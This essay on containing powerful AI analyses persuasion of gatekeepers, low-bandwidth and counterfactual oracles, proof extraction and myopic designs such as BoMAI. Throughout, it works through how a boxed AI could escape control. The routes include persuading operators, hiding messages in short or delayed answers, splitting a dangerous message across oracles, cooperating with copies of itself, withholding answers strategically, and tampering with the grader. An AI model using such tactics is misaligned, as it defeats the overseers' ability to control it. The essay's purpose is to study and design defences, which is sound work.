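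One task in *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a gatekeeper's decision. In it, an AI coding assistant tried to get permission to read and change everything in the user's home directory. The other three tasks involved hiring, investment and business strategy. The study had 120 participants, and the AI helping them had a hidden goal in half of each person's tasks. Across all four tasks, users without any protection made the choice that served the AI's hidden goal 65.4% of the time. No group decided without an AI, so some users might have made the same choice anyway. Users also believed the AI was a helpful assistant, whereas a gatekeeper knows that it may be dangerous.

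Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, studied 3,208 Americans who talked to a model instructed to change their views. Some of them first read a short warning that such models can be instructed to persuade and may present only one side. The warning reduced the change in their views by 48.1%. Also telling people which way the model would argue made no detectable difference.

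Warnings seem to help shoppers less. In Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, shoppers were told explicitly that a chatbot would promote certain products, and those products were labeled "Sponsored", but the chatbot's persuasion still wasn't apparent to them. The researchers suggest that people may have noticed the label without applying it to what the chatbot was telling them.

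A trained gatekeeper would have far more than a paragraph of warning and a much stronger reason to resist. These experiments don't measure how much those advantages would help, but they do suggest that an AI can still sway people who know it is trying to persuade them.

The AI also needs to persuade the gatekeeper only once. If each conversation independently carried a 1% chance of release, the chance of at least one release in a hundred conversations would be 63%. The experts in the 2026 comparison faced an AI in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, but a gatekeeper might talk to one every working day for a year. The researchers list the effect of repeated conversations among the questions that still need study.

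### More gatekeepers, or gatekeepers with less power

An obvious precaution is to appoint several gatekeepers. Yudkowsky's rules excluded committees, but he listed them among the variants others might try. In one version, the AI has to convince all the members or a majority. In another, it can speak to each member in secret, and the members may report these conversations to one another truthfully or falsely.

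How much a committee helps depends on what its members can do alone. Suppose there are five gatekeepers, and the AI has the same chance of persuading each one, independently of the others.

| Who can open the box | Chance of release if the AI persuades each with a chance of 10% | Chance of release if the AI persuades each with a chance of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| A single gatekeeper | 10% | 60% |
| Five, who must all agree | 0.001% | 7.8% |
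| Five, by majority vote | 0.9% | 68% |
| Any one of five | 41% | 99% |

A committee is worse than a single gatekeeper if any member can open the box alone. In one of Yudkowsky's variants, each member is physically able to free the AI but has the right to do so only together with the rest. A lock that needs five keys would be safer. A majority vote helps against a weak persuader but makes release more likely against a strong one, since an AI that is more likely than not to persuade each member is even more likely to persuade most of them.

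The figures for unanimity look best, but they assume that the members decide independently. If all the members hear the same arguments from the same AI, an argument that persuades one may persuade the rest, and a member who has changed sides can try to persuade the others. If whatever persuades one member persuades them all, requiring five gatekeepers to agree is no safer than relying on one.

A second AI could advise the gatekeeper instead. Wachowiak and colleagues tested a "warden", a model that read the conversation and could send the user private warnings but could not block anything. With a warden present, the share of decisions that served the first AI's hidden goal fell from 65.4% to 30.4%. In the file-access task it fell by 39 percentage points. But when the first AI was honest, the warden reduced the share of users' choices that were right by 8.6 percentage points.

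The warden was a weaker model than the AI it monitored, which is encouraging for the hope of supervising a clever AI with a simpler, better-understood one. But the two models were only one generation apart. Because the warden has to read everything the first AI writes, a much cleverer AI might be able to mislead both the warden and the gatekeeper.

Another possibility is to have different people talk to the AI and control its release. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a discussion on a games forum, one contributor suggests giving control of the links to the outside world to people who have little or no contact with the AI. The operator then couldn't release the AI even if it fully persuaded them to.

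The operator might then argue the AI's case to the people who can release it. Using their own words, they would probably be less persuasive than the AI. In the comparison with human experts, ordinary people shifted opinions only about a third as far as the AI did. This safeguard disappears if the operator can forward the AI's own text. But if the people making the decision never see what the AI writes, they have to rely on the operator's account or on their own tests. Separating the roles also doesn't protect against harmful plans and designs, because an operator who can't release the AI can still follow its advice.

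A laboratory could also require a gatekeeper who wants to release the AI to spend some weeks away from it and then confirm the decision. In Yudkowsky's game the AI player can skip over any delay, but in reality the influence of a conversation fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. In their 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The delay would help less if the gatekeeper spent it going over an argument they had come to accept.

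The designers could also make the AI's replies shorter and slower. In the comparison with experts, the AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points and it only tied with the coached debaters. Those debaters still shifted opinions by nearly 10 points, so the restricted AI remained persuasive.

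Removing the conversation does not prevent persuasion either. In the 2025 experiments, participants who read a single 200-word message from GPT-4o, with no chance to reply, changed their views about 70% as much as those who had a full conversation with it. At six characters a word and eight bits a character, such a message is 9,600 bits, or about a twenty-fourth of the data in the two-hour typed session. To prevent persuasion, designers would have to allow only answers too short to contain an argument, such as yes or no.

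## How much good and how much harm can a few bits do?

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), an analysis of ways to control an oracle, Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom considered allowing it only three answers: "yes", "no" and "undetermined". The operators would split complicated questions into simple ones that fit these answers, and experts would check the results.

A choice among three answers carries only about 1.58 bits (log₂ 3), but splitting a question into several produces more answers. A hundred such answers carry about 158 bits, enough to encode about 20 characters of text, such as a phone number or a short web address. If the AI may instead give a probability to three decimal places, it picks one of about a thousand numbers, so each answer carries about 10 bits.

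*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* mentions three significant figures as an example of a wider answer. But 0.734 and 0.000734 both have three significant figures, so the AI could use the zeros to send extra information unless the designers also fixed the number of decimal places.

A single answer with many possible values can leave the AI less freedom than several answers with few. If the AI can reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", an operator who wants a probability to about three decimal places has to halve the range ten times, asking whether the figure is above 0.5, then above 0.25 or 0.75, and so on. Those ten replies have 3^10, or 59,049, possible combinations, while a single number to three decimal places has only about a thousand possible values. Most of the difference comes from allowing "undetermined", since ten yes/no replies have only 1,024 combinations.

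A hidden message also needs someone to decode it. An operator looking at a column of yeses and noes wouldn't see a web address there, but a person or another AI searching the log for patterns might. *The AGI Containment Problem*, a set of slides on applying computer security to advanced AI, describes a small number of multiple-choice questions as the strictest possible policy, because a few bits leave "no room to hide messages or tricks". That is roughly right for coded messages, but an answer can also do harm by its plain meaning.

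Checking the answers helps only if people could have worked them out, given enough time. Armstrong suggests asking only questions of this kind and having experts test a random sample of the answers. The experts draw the sample after the AI has answered, so that it can't behave well just for the test. If a thousand answers all pass, the share of wrong ones is probably below 0.3%. This is good evidence about the average answer, but much weaker evidence about the one that matters most. If the AI tells a single lie in 10,000 answers and the experts test 1,000, they have a 10% chance of finding it.

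He also suggests putting the same question to several slightly different oracles that can't communicate, because a lie would work only if they all told it. Short answers undermine this check. If a question has 1,024 possible answers, 1,023 of them are wrong, and two oracles lying independently would rarely choose the same one, but a yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so any two oracles that lie about it will agree.

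### One output that opens the box

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe the problem with a simple decision model. The oracle receives a question and chooses one output from the set *o*₁, *o*₂, ..., *o*ₙ, *e*. Any of the ordinary outputs, *o*₁ to *o*ₙ, ends the episode, and the oracle receives the reward its answer has earned. The output *e* eventually leads to the oracle's release, which brings it the highest possible reward.

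The model leaves open how *e* works. It could be an argument, a bribe or a design with a hidden flaw. Since nobody knows how capable a future AI might be, Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed the worst, that such an output exists and the oracle can find it. An oracle that maximises its reward will then choose *e* whatever the question.

Their low-bandwidth oracle has to choose from a list *L* of allowed answers that does not include *e*. In the smallest version, *L* contains only "yes" and "no". To allow more general answers, the designers could estimate *K*, the length of the shortest dangerous message, and permit only messages shorter than that. The oracle would still prefer to escape, but none of the answers open to it would lead there. (It must also care only about the reward for its current answer, a condition known as episodic reward.)

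Now suppose the designers trust any message of 5 bits, so that *L* has 2^5, or 32, members. They want to ask a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They might build two oracles and ask one for the first 5 bits and the other for the last 5. Together the oracles can produce any pair of messages from *L*. This set of pairs, written *L* × *L*, has 32 × 32 = 1,024 members. The designers have approved the 32 short messages but have not checked the 1,024 long ones, any of which might be *e*. Each oracle could then supply half of *e* by sending an approved message.

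The danger depends on whether people can judge one half of the answer without the other. Suppose a water company is looking for a leak in one of 1,024 sections of pipe, divided into 32 districts of 32 sections each. One oracle names the district. The engineers confirm it with a flow meter, reward the oracle and shut it down before asking another oracle for the section. Neither oracle gains by contributing to a joint message, because each has to get its own half right.

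Neither half of a ten-bit safe combination opens the safe, so the operator has to read both halves before testing the combination. By then, a dangerous message would already have arrived in full. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that people can break into small parts and verify one at a time.

The same problem affects a single oracle that plans across many questions. If it answers a hundred questions, each with three possible answers, it can give about 5 × 10^47 different sequences of answers. The designers can't have approved every sequence, even if they approved each of the three answers.

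### How short is short enough?

Armstrong and O'Rourke offer no method for estimating *K*. They note only that designers who are unsure of it may have to use a much smaller list than they would like.

The designers could try reading every message on the list before the AI chooses one. At ten seconds each, one person could read all 32 five-bit messages in about five minutes, and all 1,048,576 twenty-bit messages in about a year of eight-hour days. Forty-bit messages would take nearly 350,000 years without a break. Reading every message therefore becomes impractical at around 20 bits, which is about 13 answers with three options each.

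The reader would also need to know what question the message answers. "Valve 14" is harmless if the question was which valve to oil, but may be disastrous if it was which valve to open. *K* therefore depends on more than the message, and designers would have to estimate it again for each kind of question and for the people who will act on the answer.

In persuasion experiments in 2025, 200-word messages of about 9,600 bits each changed people's political views. If such a message counts as dangerous, *K* is at most about 9,600 bits, but the experiments don't show how much lower it might be.

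Computer security specialists had to answer a similar question about leaks. The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), for computers that hold secret information, has a chapter called *A Guideline on Covert Channels*. It gives rough rate limits for covert channels like the one Lampson described. The table shows how long it would take at each limit to send the 9,600-bit persuasive message and a 56-bit key for the standard American cipher of the time.

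| Rate | Guideline | Time to send the key | Time to send the persuasive message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits a second | Any faster rate is "high" | 0.56 seconds | 96 seconds |
| 1 bit a second | Slower rates are acceptable in most settings | 56 seconds | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 1 bit in 10 seconds | Administrators should be able to audit faster channels | 9 minutes 20 seconds | About 27 hours |

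The upper limit was about 100 bits a second because many computer terminals ran at that speed, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak secrets as fast as a terminal displayed text. The limit of one bit a second was not set lower because slowing a covert channel often slows the computer for its legitimate users too. Neither figure is an estimate of how many bits it takes to do harm.

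An operator who asked a three-way oracle one question a minute would receive about 0.026 bits a second, roughly a quarter of the rate at which the guideline calls for auditing.

Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, showed why a low rate does not protect a short secret. They described a channel that slows down with each bit. The first bit takes 1 tick of a clock, the second takes 2, the third takes 4, and the *n*th takes 2^(*n*−1). Sending *n* bits takes 2^*n* − 1 ticks, so the average rate is *n*/(2^*n* − 1), which falls towards zero as the message gets longer. Capacity is a limit over very long messages, so this channel's capacity is zero. Yet it delivers any 4-bit message without error in 15 ticks. If a tick lasts a second, a 10-bit message takes 17 minutes and a 20-bit message takes about 12 days.

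Under the proposed "small message criterion", which is meant to be used alongside capacity, the owner of a system would decide how long a leaked message they could tolerate, and how quickly and accurately it could arrive. For an AI box, this means limiting both the rate and the total number of bits that people receive before somebody reviews the project. A slow terminal gives the operators more time to notice that something is wrong, but a harmful message as short as "yes" can still get through quickly.

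Security measures of this kind can make a system useless, and Moskowitz and Kang warned against ending up with a "secure brick". In one of their examples, 15 users of a database must all approve each update, and one of them could leak secrets by voting to reject. The designers can obscure this signal by making everyone reject updates at random. If each user rejects 10% of the time, an honest user needs about five attempts to get an update through. At 30%, it takes about 211.

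### Questions with short answers

A low-bandwidth oracle's usefulness depends on how many valuable questions have short, checkable answers.

| Question | Length of the answer | How people could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Which of 32 districts has the leak? | 5 bits | Read the flow meters |
| Which of 32 shares will rise most next week? | 5 bits | Wait a week, though the answer may move the price |
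| What is the smaller of the two prime factors of this 2,048-bit number? | About 1,024 bits | Divide |
| Does this theorem have a proof? | 1 bit | Have a program check the proof inside the box |
| Should the government sign this treaty? | 1 bit | No test would settle it |

The length of an answer is a poor guide to how much influence it gives the AI. The prime factor is 1,024 bits long, but the AI can only supply it or not, because any other number would fail the test. The treaty question takes one bit, but the AI can choose either answer and nobody can show that it chose wrongly.

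For Armstrong and O'Rourke, the list *L* is only part of the question, and the rule for rewarding the oracle supplies the rest. If *L* is a list of shares, they suggest the reward

*R*(*o*) = (|*L*| − *r*(*o*)) / (|*L*| − 1),

where |*L*| is the number of shares on the list and *r*(*o*) is the chosen share's rank at the end of the week. With 32 shares, the oracle earns 1 for picking the best, 30/31 for the second best and 0 for the worst.

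The rule need not be this precise. One proposal for finding the most promising of several research projects is to fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better judges think its choice turned out. Their judgment can be entirely subjective. This makes the design far more useful than a yes/no machine for arithmetic, but it also means that the oracle is rewarded for choosing projects that look good to the judges.

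Predictions have a further problem. If investors hear that the oracle has picked a share, they may buy it and push up the price. Suppose they trust the oracle so much that whichever share it names goes to the top. All 32 answers then earn the full reward, and the oracle can choose among them for any reason at all. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider these the worst questions to ask, because the oracle determines the outcome instead of describing it. (Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, avoids the problem by learning only from answers that nobody reads.)

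The location of a leak is a better subject, because the pipe leaks in the same place whether or not anyone has heard the answer. They also accept questions that are "top answer preserving". To define these, they add a blank answer, ∅, to the list and require that

argmax E(*R*(*o*′) | *o* = ∅) = argmax E(*R*(*o*′)),

where both sides range over the answers *o*′ in *L*. In words, the answer with the highest expected reward if the oracle stays silent must also be the best one when it speaks. A share that would have risen most anyway, and rises even further after the announcement, meets this condition.

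### Getting a proof out one bit at a time

People can usually check a formal proof much more easily than they can find one, so proofs are attractive things to request from an AI they don't trust. *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (Christiano, 2010) considers how to get them from an AI that wants to destroy civilisation. It imagines the AI as a genie in a bottle that can speak only through a filter. The owner can destroy the genie or release it into a world from which it can't affect ours, and the genie cares more about which of these happens than about anything else.

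One of his examples was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. A filter that lets through any valid proof would be unsafe, because a theorem can have many valid proofs and the genie could choose one that also encodes a threat. He therefore had the filter withhold the proof and report only whether it was valid. To prevent the genie from signalling through its timing, the filter might accept proofs for ten minutes and always report at the end.

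This gives the owner a single bit. Christiano's method for recovering the whole proof uses many bits, each from a new genie. The owner asks for a proof one digit long, then one two digits long, and so on until a genie succeeds. Then the owner asks whether there is a proof of that length beginning with 0, and works through the remaining digits in the same way.

Suppose the shortest proofs are four digits long, and there are two of them, 0110 and 1011. (Real proofs are far longer.) The owner asks whether a genie can find a proof beginning with 0, and the answer is yes. The answer for 00 is no, so the owner tries 01 and gets a yes. The answer for 010 is no, but 011 gets a yes, and so does 0110. The owner ends up with the proof that comes first in numerical order, and no genie has chosen it.

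This takes up to two questions per digit. Christiano also described a much faster version that needs about 80 questions for a proof a trillion digits long. The owner adds random conditions, each of which rules out about half of the possible proofs, until probably only one valid proof remains. The last genie can then hand over the whole proof, since the filter would reject anything else.

The weakness is in the "no" answers. A genie has to give the filter a proof to produce a "yes", but when it gives none, the owner can't tell whether it couldn't find a proof or chose to withhold one. In the four-digit example, suppose 1011 contains the threat. If a genie is asked for a proof beginning with 0 and pretends to have found nothing, the owner moves on to proofs beginning with 1 and recovers 1011. The genie has changed the result by withholding one proof, even though the filter worked perfectly.

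To prevent this, Christiano proposed that the owner punish failure by destroying the genie. He argued that no genie would sacrifice itself to help a later one. Commenters replied that genies in the same position could predict each other's reasoning and cooperate without communicating. Christiano came to agree and added a note to the post that the scheme "doesn't work at all". The problem resembles that of the two 5-bit oracles, because individually harmless bits can form a harmful sequence.

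*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI*, a later LessWrong post, proposes making the AI prove its "no" answers too, using interactive proofs. In these, a checker with limited computing power questions a powerful but untrustworthy prover, using random choices that the prover can't see. A colour-blind person could use the same idea to test a friend's claim that two balls are different colours. The colour-blind person puts the balls behind their back, secretly decides at random whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. A friend who sees no difference would answer correctly 20 times in a row by luck only about once in a million attempts.

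Computer scientists have proved that such a checker can, in principle, settle any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. (In technical terms, the complexity classes IP and PSPACE are equal.) One such problem is whether a theorem has any proof beginning with 0, among proofs of a fixed length. A false "no" would almost certainly fail the check, so the AI could only choose whether and when to answer. However, nobody knows how much extra work the AI would have to do for these checks.

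### What is a verified theorem worth?

Even if the scheme worked, its owners would still need something valuable to ask. According to *Relevant limited AI*, Yudkowsky objects that nobody has a plan that could save the world if people knew which theorems had proofs. Such an oracle would not stop others from building less restricted AIs, and humanity is too poorly coordinated to build only these oracles. The oracle's owners would also have to state the theorem first. They could ask the AI to suggest important theorems, but that would give it a much wider choice of what to send.

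In 2026, AI systems began to produce the kind of proofs Christiano had wanted. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had developed with the company's model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics certified the proof within a day.

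They used several independent checking programs, two of which have been formally proven never to accept an incorrect proof. They ran the checks on an inert copy, in case the original files contained malicious code. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), they also confirmed that the theorem matched the original hypothesis and that the proof used no extra assumptions. Without this step, a program could accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

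A proof written in ordinary prose would be harder to handle safely. OpenAI tried ten research-level problems in *Our First Proof submissions* and noted that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review". To review a proof, experts have to read what the AI has written, which a narrow channel is meant to avoid. *Our First Proof submissions* and the Riemann case together suggest that, with Lean, people can learn that a theorem is true without reading any of the AI's argument.

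Learning only that the Riemann hypothesis was true was worth very little to mathematicians. They had assumed it was for decades, as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* points out. Shannon's measure assigns −log₂ *p* bits to an event of probability *p*, so if they had been 99% sure, a "yes" gave them about a seventieth of a bit. They hoped to learn far more from the proof, which they expected to spend months studying.

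Even at ten characters a line, the proof comes to more than a billion bits. A proof-only oracle would have kept all of them in the box. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Fields Medal winner James Maynard was excited by the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. He also noted that no human yet fully understands it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen made a similar complaint about an AI proof in his own field, writing that its Lean version gave him no understanding.

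Sometimes, though, just learning that a proof exists helps. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten AI-generated results, including one on the existence of nonsofic groups, an open question in algebra. Other models then proved that result too, through ordinary chat interfaces. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi took this as evidence that the main obstacle is often asking the right question. A "yes" from a proof-only oracle could likewise help mathematicians decide which problems to work on, especially if they had expected a "no". But these models might have succeeded earlier if someone had asked them, so it is hard to say how much the announcement helped.

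Proofs might be more valuable outside pure mathematics. *Provably safe systems* (2023) describes DNA synthesis machines that won't operate without a proof of safety, and chips that run only AI programs with a safety certificate. This approach is appealing because even the most powerful AI cannot prove a false theorem. But someone would have to express "safe for humans" as a theorem, and nobody knows how. If the theorem states the wrong condition, a drug could come with a flawless proof and still poison people.

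Engineers have more success with narrower properties. For example, they can state exactly that a program must never write outside its own part of memory, and they would benefit from a proof that it never does. In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, Sarma and Hay (2017) note that people already use theorem provers to verify critical software and hardware. They propose connecting these tools to computer algebra systems, which solve equations, to make more reliable oracles for mathematics.

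But if the AI writes the program as well as the proof, it can choose among all the programs that satisfy the requirement, and some of them may do harm in ways the requirement doesn't cover. Asking for the first program in numerical order that satisfies the requirement would remove this choice in theory, if the AI could find it.

These uses partly answer Yudkowsky. A proof-only oracle could make software more secure and save mathematicians years of work. But, as he argued, it would not prevent someone else from building a dangerous AI.

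### Steering people with true answers and silence

An AI can influence its questioners without giving a wrong answer. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns that even an oracle with three possible answers could steer human development.

Suppose a laboratory has eight designs for a reactor and asks an AI to prove that each one meets a safety specification. The AI could do so for all eight, but it gives a proof only for the fifth, so the laboratory builds that one. The proof is correct, and a program has checked it, but the AI has made a three-bit choice for the laboratory by selecting one design from eight. If the specification has a gap, the AI could have picked the design that is most dangerous because of it.

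*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* treats strategic silence, in which an AI deliberately holds back answers, as a potentially fatal obstacle. The operators can replace an AI that they suspect of holding back, or give the same problems to different AIs and compare the results. But they can't easily distinguish a refusal from an honest failure unless they know how difficult the problem is, and they often won't know this when the AI is much cleverer than they are. The AI can also send a message by delaying its answer, so the operators should set a deadline, count a late answer as no answer, and look at nothing until the deadline has passed.

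People could also write down in advance which question they will ask after each result, and what they will do after the last one. With three questions, each ending in either a proof or no proof, the plan has eight possible endings. People can examine all eight before they switch on the AI, and abandon the plan if any is unacceptable. With twenty questions, the plan has more than a million endings, about as many as one person could read in a year. To write such a plan, people must also know where the research might lead, and if they know that, they might need the AI less.

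How much harm an answer can do depends on the options people are prepared to act on. Suppose a health ministry has to choose between two vaccines, and knows that one would save 1,000 more lives than the other but has no idea which. Choosing at random would save 500 of those lives on average. Following a correct one-bit answer would save all 1,000, and following a wrong one would save none. If the answer is correct with probability *h*, following it saves on average 500 × (2*h* − 1) more lives than choosing at random, which is positive whenever *h* is above one half.

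The calculation changes if the question is whether to switch on a machine that nobody understands. If the ministry leaves the machine off, it loses only the benefits, but a mistaken "yes" might cause a disaster. If the disaster would be 1,000 times as bad as the benefits are good, the ministry should act on a "yes" only if it is more than 99.9% sure the answer is correct.

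## Does a narrow channel work whatever the AI wants?

Even with a narrow channel, the AI picks its own answers, so their safety depends on what it is trying to achieve with them. A ministry that needs to be 99.9% sure of a one-bit answer has to judge why the AI gave it. The early advocates of boxing hoped to avoid such judgments, because the makers would not know what a new AI would try to do, and a concrete wall stops a hostile machine as well as a friendly one. Later designers accepted that the AI's goals matter and added conditions on them, typically that the AI cares only about its score on the current question. These conditions require much less than sharing human values.

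### Resetting and episodic reward

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested resetting an oracle to a saved copy after each answer, so that it has no memory of earlier questions. This makes it harder for the oracle to spread a plan over many harmless-looking answers, because it would have to work out which part comes next without that memory.

An AI whose memory is erased between questions may still be able to infer its place in the sequence from the question itself. Operators restore some of the erased memory when they number or date their questions, or quote an earlier answer in a follow-up. Identical copies might then cooperate without communicating, like Christiano's genies. If every copy works out the same message, the copy answering question 57 can send the 57th piece of it.

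Resetting also doesn't change the oracle's goals. If it wants to get out and one answer is enough to escape, it doesn't need a memory.

Episodic reward, which depends only on the current question, is meant to remove an oracle's motive for a long plan. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and an answer altered to carry part of a hidden message earns 0.9. After ten altered answers the message is complete, somebody acts on it, and the oracle gains control of its own score, which is worth 100 points to it. An oracle that adds up its points over all its questions will lose 1 point over the ten answers to gain 100, but one that counts only the current question will answer correctly every time, because 1 is more than 0.9.

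The example assumes that the 100 points arrive later. If the oracle is still waiting for its score when people read its answer, it could use that one answer to get itself released and collect the maximum score. The operators could prevent this by giving the oracle its score and switching it off before anyone reads the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that this would be safe but useless, because an oracle that gets the same score for every answer has no incentive to answer correctly.

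### Learning from answers that nobody reads

Their counterfactual oracle keeps the early shutdown but still gives the oracle a reason to be right:

1. The operators ask for the value of some quantity *F*, such as a company's profit next quarter, and the oracle outputs a number *o*.
2. With a small probability, say 1%, an erasure event *E* occurs and nobody ever sees *o*. An automatic system waits for the real profit, compares it with *o* and pays the oracle a score *S*(*F*, *o*).
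3. Otherwise the oracle gets nothing and the operators shut it down. Only then do they read *o*.

Let *I*_E be 1 if the erasure occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is then

*R* = *I*_E *S*(*F*, *o*),

and its expected value, writing 𝔼 for an average over what might happen, is

𝔼(*R*) = P(*E*) × 𝔼(*S*(*F*, *o*) | *E*).

The oracle can't change P(*E*), which multiplies the score of every answer equally. It can't change *F* through its readers either, because nobody reads an erased answer. Even a very persuasive escape message wouldn't raise the oracle's score, because answers are scored only when they are erased, and then the message would count as a bad forecast.

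The best forecast depends on the scoring rule. A "proper" scoring rule is one whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports the expected value of *F*. The commonest is minus the squared error, −(*F* − *o*)². To see that it is proper, write *m* for 𝔼(*F* | *E*), the average profit if nobody reads the forecast. Then

𝔼((*F* − *o*)² | *E*) = Var(*F* | *E*) + (*m* − *o*)².

The oracle cannot affect the first term, the variance of the profit, and the second term is zero only when *o* = *m*. For example, if the company is equally likely to earn 4 or 8, a forecast of 6 has an average squared error of 4, while a forecast of 4 or 8 has an average squared error of 8. The oracle therefore reports 𝔼(*F* | *E*), the expected profit in a world where nobody sees its answer.

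Any smooth, strictly convex function *g* also gives a proper rule, *S*(*F*, *o*) = *g*(*o*) + (*F* − *o*)*g*′(*o*). The expected score is the height, at *m*, of the tangent to *g* at *o*. The tangent lies below the curve everywhere except at *o*, so the oracle maximizes its expected score by choosing *o* = *m*.

This argument doesn't limit the length of the answer. The operators can ask many questions at once and add up the scores, so the channel no longer has to be narrow in bits. An assumption about the oracle's motive, along with some engineering, replaces the bit limit. For instance, if the score is minus the squared error, it is never above zero, so the oracle would rather avoid an erasure, whereas with a positive score it would welcome one. Either way, the oracle has a reason to influence the random draw that decides whether the answer is erased, and the designers have to prevent it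 from doing so.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecasts, the companies earned 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If investors and customers saw a company's forecast, they reacted to it, and the company earned 70% of what it would have earned otherwise plus 60% of the forecast.

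Take a company that would have earned 6. If the oracle publicly forecasts 6, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A forecaster who wanted to be right in public would look for a self-confirming number, one that comes true once people have heard it:

*o* = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6*o*, so 0.4*o* = 4.2 and *o* = 10.5.

The network learned only from erasures, and its error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on published ones. Publishing even a perfect counterfactual forecast makes the company earn 30% more than predicted, which gives an average squared error of about 19 over the 26 companies. Users can't simply correct for this, because if they publish 7.8 instead of 6, the profit rises to 8.88, and further corrections lead them towards 10.5.

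An investor might reasonably prefer 10.5, since it is the forecast that comes true. But an oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts is also rewarded for making them come true. The online discussion *problems with counterfactual oracles* recalls Armstrong's example of an oracle that predicts a company's shares will be worth nothing. Customers and investors lose confidence, and the company goes bankrupt because of the forecast. A counterfactual oracle gains no reward from influencing events this way, though people can still overreact to an honest forecast.

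For "top answer preserving" questions, where giving an answer doesn't change which answer is best, a low-bandwidth oracle will give the same answer as a counterfactual one. Designers can easily misjudge which questions qualify. For example, "Which company will earn the most?" doesn't qualify in the 26-company market, though it may seem to. The best company earns 25 if nobody hears a forecast, but a public forecast of 20 for the sixth-best company raises that company's profit to 26. An oracle could name any of the top six and be right.

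### What the counterfactual oracle takes for granted

The automatic system has to find out what happened without anyone having read the answer. Operators who ask whether a medical treatment works must therefore be willing to test it whenever the answer is erased. They also can't ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first might foresee this and would then predict what happens once people have read the second one's answer. A rival firm publishing forecasts from its own oracle would cause the same problem.

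The oracle also learns only from erasures. At an erasure rate of 1%, it learns from one question in a hundred. Raising the rate to 50% lets it learn from half the questions, but its owners lose those answers. Participants in *problems with counterfactual oracles* added that the long run of zeros from the other episodes might mislead a learning system. One suggested skipping the learning step in those episodes, which seems to solve that part of the problem.

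The grader is harder to secure. The design replaces a person who might be manipulated with a machine that supposedly can't be, and one participant asked how anyone would build a machine that could withstand a superintelligence. The oracle might tamper with the system that tracks the share price so that the recorded price always matches the forecast. People would have trouble noticing, because they have promised not to look at the forecast. A simple grader that only subtracts one number from another gives the oracle less to attack, but it still needs a source for the true profit.

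The oracle's goal must also be strictly episodic, meaning that it cares only about the current question. An intelligent oracle would know that a nearly identical copy will face a similar question after it shuts down. If it wants its copies to succeed too, it has a reason to escape. Even if the designers manage to make it care only about the current question, it might still help later copies escape, depending on how it makes decisions. Under causal decision theory, an agent counts only what its own action causes, so it gains nothing by freeing a later copy. Under functional decision theory, it treats its choice as settling what every agent with the same reasoning does. Each copy might then free the next, expecting that an earlier copy had done the same for it.

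In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, Armstrong (2019) concluded that a program that only predicts how a sequence continues could replace the reward-maximising oracle in the counterfactual design. Designers would then not need to give the oracle the right goal, provided that training really does produce a predictor with no goals of its own.

### Locking the operator in

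*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes protecting the world from a persuasive AI by sealing the person it talks to in the room with it. The AI is called BoMAI, short for "boxed myopic AI", where "myopic" means that it looks no further than the current episode. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and awards points between 0 and 1. The operator can leave by pressing a button, but this ends the episode before the door opens, and the AI scores 0 for every remaining step.

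Suppose an episode has 100 steps, and at step 40 the AI persuades the operator to go out and act on its behalf. The AI gives up as many as 60 points, and whatever the operator does outside comes too late to earn any back. Power over the outside world is therefore worthless to the AI, even if the operator would do anything it asked. The messages can be long and persuasive because they can't affect the outside world until the rewards are final.

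BoMAI learns by weighing a large set of world-models, each a possible account of how its actions lead to observations and rewards. It acts on the most probable one, except in some episodes where a human mentor chooses its actions. The more BoMAI expects to learn from the mentor, the more often it lets the mentor act. This happens less and less over time because BoMAI starts with only a finite amount to learn. The first main theorem is that BoMAI's expected reward per episode is eventually at least as high as the mentor's.

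The safety theorem took more work, because Cohen and colleagues found a gap in the simple argument. The computer stores the operator's points as numbers in its memory. BoMAI might believe that its reward is the stored number, and that somebody could be tricked into altering it after the door opens. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this belief fits all of BoMAI's experience as well as the correct one does, so further experience won't refute it.

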